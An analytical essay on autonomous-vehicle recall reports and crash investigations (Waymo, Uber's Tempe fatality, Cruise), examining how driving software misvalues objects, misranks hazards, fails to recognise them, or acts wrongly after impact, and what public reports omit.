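On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that its cars could hit a pole or similar permanent object if four things were true at once:

1. The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
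2. The perception system had given the object a low "damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
4. Nothing else near the object would have made the car react and steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the report. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, which helps the planner decide how hard to try to avoid it. A car needs some such estimate, because one that braked as hard for a plastic bag as for a pole would often endanger the traffic behind it. But relying on this score means that the perception system does part of the harm ranking, so a car whose planner has sensible weights can still hit a pole if the pole's score is too low.

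The fourth condition suggests that some cars had been missing poles by luck. If a rubbish bin stood next to the pole, the car would have steered around the bin and missed both. A tester who recorded only whether the car hit the pole would not have noticed the low score.

The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges to the map where they were missing near poles. Every car had both updates by 6 June. The map change keeps cars away from a surveyed pole even if the software still gives the pole the wrong damage score. A penalty for entering mapped forecourts would similarly keep cars away from gas pumps.

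A gas pump could meet the same four conditions, though not easily. The kerb between the street and the forecourt is probably a hard edge on the map, but the driveway has no kerb. If the score mostly measures damage to the car, it might be low for a pump that breaks away on impact. Bollards, parked cars or customers near the pump would normally make the car keep away. The pump is therefore least protected when the forecourt is empty, and a fire could still injure the car's passengers.

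In its public letter about the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA's only explanation is that a car "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object". The letter alone doesn't show whether the software had missed the pole or underrated it.

### Gates, chains and floodwater

A year later, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) described collisions with gates, chains across the road and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked the company in May 2024 about seven of these collisions, the earliest from December 2022, and Waymo then reported nine more. None of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to how its software either detected the barrier or responded to it, but doesn't say how many had each cause. A thin chain is hard for sensors to pick up, so some cars may not have detected anything in the way. A car that detected a gate and drove into it anyway would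 have made a different mistake, more like the one with the pole.

The recall covered 1,212 vehicles. The remedy was a software release that Waymo installed between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo wrote that the release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gave no figure. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, midway through the installation, and the report doesn't include the software version that car was running. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide to hold the recall until May 2025. Fixing the cars before starting the recall was better for safety, but the public description of the defect came six months after Waymo began installing the fix.

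Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove on. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such flooded lanes on faster roads.

Slowing down is a sensible response to most uncertain hazards, including the dog, but a planner that only slows down will handle floodwater badly because the car still enters the same depth of water. Waymo doesn't explain why the car kept going. The planner may have given too much weight to the danger of the car being hit from behind if it stopped on a fast road.

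This recall covered 3,791 vehicles and began with only an interim remedy, in which Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to amend its report, which didn't describe a final remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, after the interim remedy, because its cars were entering flooded streets.

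The report also leaves out how the April trip ended. According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), the flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. Waymo's chronology, which starts on 20 April, doesn't mention that earlier incident.

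### Leaving one danger for a worse one

The closest official parallel to swerving around a dog and into a gas pump involves freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise the zone, or both. The two public versions, dated 17 June and 2 July, describe the defect in the same words. NHTSA (2026) dates the original report to 12 June.

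The chronology lists 13 events. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo writes that these cars did not recognise the signs, which is a recognition error. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo again gives the cause as a recognition error, a move to avoid something else, or both, so anywhere from none to all seven of these cars could have made such a move.

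In June, Waymo described the remedy only as software to keep cars out of construction zones and to detect when they were inside one. In July, it specified that the new software recognises the zones better, slows down when it may be in one, and will "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". The earlier software probably ranked these hazards wrongly, since Waymo would have had little reason to change a correct ranking.

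Neither version identifies the other hazards, which may have been slow trucks, vehicles cutting in, or queues of stopped traffic. A planner that mainly looks for free space would tend to favor a closed lane, since it is often the emptiest part of the freeway. The danger comes from the workers and machines further along. A car trying to avoid a dog could favor a gas station forecourt at a quiet hour for the same reason.

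The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips. The company began installing the new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports two further incidents. Three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other cities. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed a new recall on 19 November without a finished remedy.

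*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with the 13 that Waymo had listed for the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown by the autumn, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the spring list may be incomplete. Even so, the counts don't indicate that the June remedy solved most of the problem, or show whether the priority was still wrong or the software was still failing to recognise closed lanes.

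### A good rule with a bad prediction

Waymo's most explicit account of a ranking error concerns school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. Waymo's software had a rule for this, and another that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two rules conflicted after a software release in August 2025. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road, while children might still have been crossing.

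The rule about blocking buses was older than the update, but the update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software became more likely to predict that the driver of a stopped bus intended to move. An engineer who compared the rules before and after the update would not have found the problem.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that stops the software from ranking clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, but CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 incidents by 5 December, including one after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had deployed it.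 Some cars may have passed buses for reasons unrelated to the conflict between the two rules.

The same thing could happen with dogs. Suppose an update improves the prediction of running animals, so the software gives a higher probability that a dog will keep running straight. The software then rates steering around the dog as safer than before, and the car may swerve where it used to brake, although nobody has changed the weight on the dog's life or the penalty for leaving the road. Developers should therefore repeat the gas station tests after updates to perception or prediction, even when the planner stays the same.

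### Waiting to be sure

The earliest well-documented case predates all of these recalls. In March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

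The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software kept changing its label for her and was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says each new label also reset the tracking. The software therefore kept losing the record of movement that would have shown she was crossing.

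At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified the object as stationary and planned a swerve around it. Almost immediately, it reclassified the object as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan, which hadn't allowed for the movement. It detected an emergency at 1.2 seconds.

Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, because false alarms were common. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human in the driver's seat time to take over, but she was watching a video on her phone. *Blind Spot* says instead that Uber had disabled emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. In both accounts, the company accepted a slower response to real emergencies in exchange for fewer needless emergency maneuvers.

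The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. If it had reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 8 m/s², it would have hit her at an estimated 18 mph, a speed that most pedestrians survive. After that one-second delay, it would have hit her at about 36 mph even if the brakes had acted instantly.

Waiting isn't always wrong, since needless hard braking can also injure people. Suppose that the software has N false alarms for every real emergency, that each needless stop seriously injures someone with probability r, and that a one-second wait would eliminate all the false alarms. If the wait also raises the chance of a serious injury in a real emergency by Δ, it reduces the total harm only if

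N × r > Δ

If r is 1 in 10,000 and Δ is 0.5, both invented values, waiting makes sense only when there are more than 5,000 false alarms for every real emergency. Software with that many false alarms shouldn't be used on public roads. If a dog's death counts for a hundredth of a serious injury, the right-hand side falls to 0.005, and waiting makes sense above 50 false alarms per real emergency. A developer might therefore reasonably let the car wait longer before braking hard for something that looks like a small animal. But this is safe only if the software can reliably distinguish a small animal from a crouching child, and the software in the Tempe crash kept changing its classification of an adult.

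Uber changed its software extensively afterwards. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB its new version would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 40 mph, the car would then have been over 70 metres away and needed about 25 metres to stop. The claim came from Uber and concerned a crash its engineers had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence about how the new software would have handled something unfamiliar.

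### After the impact

A car can also choose badly after it has hit someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it.

Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another one. Cruise's software had misjudged the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay in place after similar crashes. Like the Waymo that drove off two years later with the cat KitKat underneath, the Cruise car moved without properly accounting for what might be under it.

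Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged a woman after hitting her, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The dragging was the only part of the incident in which the software had time to choose what to do. Anyone relying on those reports would have concluded that the car had braked for someone it had almost no chance of avoiding.

### What a report leaves out

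A list of failures can't show how often a ranking worked. Suppose Waymo's old priority for avoiding other freeway hazards had prevented 50 crashes and sent seven cars into construction zones. The recall report would list the seven and none of the 50, and a remedy that only weakened the priority could do more harm than good. The failure rate can't be calculated either, because Waymo doesn't say how many freeway construction zones its cars encountered that spring. Thirteen failures would be one in ten if the fleet had encountered 130 zones, but one in 10,000 if it had encountered 130,000.

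The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor measure of how serious a defect is. In every report, Waymo estimates that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles have the defect, because they all run the affected software, so a trivial defect would produce the same count as a deadly one. The count rose from 672 vehicles in 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026 mostly because the fleet grew.

Companies can also largely choose how they explain a defect. Waymo marked the cause as "not reported" in its reports on poles and on chains, and left the field blank in the later ones. The damage score appears only because Waymo chose to include it when describing the defect. The construction-zone report leaves out what the passengers experienced. One man told CBS News that in May his Waymo sped up in a construction zone with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

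An NTSB investigation provides much more information. The Tempe report disclosed when the software detected the woman, how it classified her, and how long its design delayed emergency braking. Outsiders would need much the same information about the dog. But the NTSB investigates only a small number of serious crashes. A car that brakes too late and kills a dog is unlikely to lead to an investigation or a recall, since both exist mainly to protect people. Even if the software gave dogs no weight, official reports might never mention it.

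### Which error the gas station would be

These cases involve four kinds of error, and each could happen on the street by the gas station.

| Error | Official example | At the gas station |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for an object | The pole with a low damage score | The software scores the pump as a light object that breaks away easily |
| Wrong priority between hazards | School buses, and probably some construction-zone entries | The software registers the danger on the forecourt but puts avoiding the dog first |
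| Hazard not recognised | The ramp closures in Phoenix, the woman in Tempe | The software fails to detect the woman beside her car |
| Wrong action after impact | The Cruise robotaxi | The car drives off after hitting the pump or the woman |

The chain and gate cases could belong in the first row or the third, because Waymo doesn't separate failures of detection from failures of response. The flooded road case is closest to the second row, if the planner was weighing the water against the danger of stopping. Uber's software made a recognition error, and its one-second wait was also a priority error, because it put avoiding false alarms ahead of braking in time.

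If a robotaxi swerved for the dog and hit the pump, an onlooker couldn't tell which error the software had made. Wrong priority would be the natural first guess, since the car would have left one danger for a worse one, as some of the Waymos probably did on the freeway. The software might also have given the pump a low score or never detected it. Investigators would need the car's logs, with its scores for the pump and for braking in the lane, to identify the error.

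Fixing one of these errors may not fix another. Suppose the planner first discards every path that hits an animal, then picks the least damaging path that remains. If the only remaining path crosses the forecourt, raising the pump's damage score from 2 to 200 won't change the car's choice. Reordering the planner's priorities won't help if the pump still has the same score as a plastic bag.

Deciding whether to move after the impact would be harder at a gas station than it was for Cruise's car. A car that always stays still after a serious collision could be left in burning fuel with its passengers inside. But moving away could drag the woman or pull a trapped hose loose. The software would need to determine what the car had hit and whether anyone was underneath, using sensors that the crash might have damaged.
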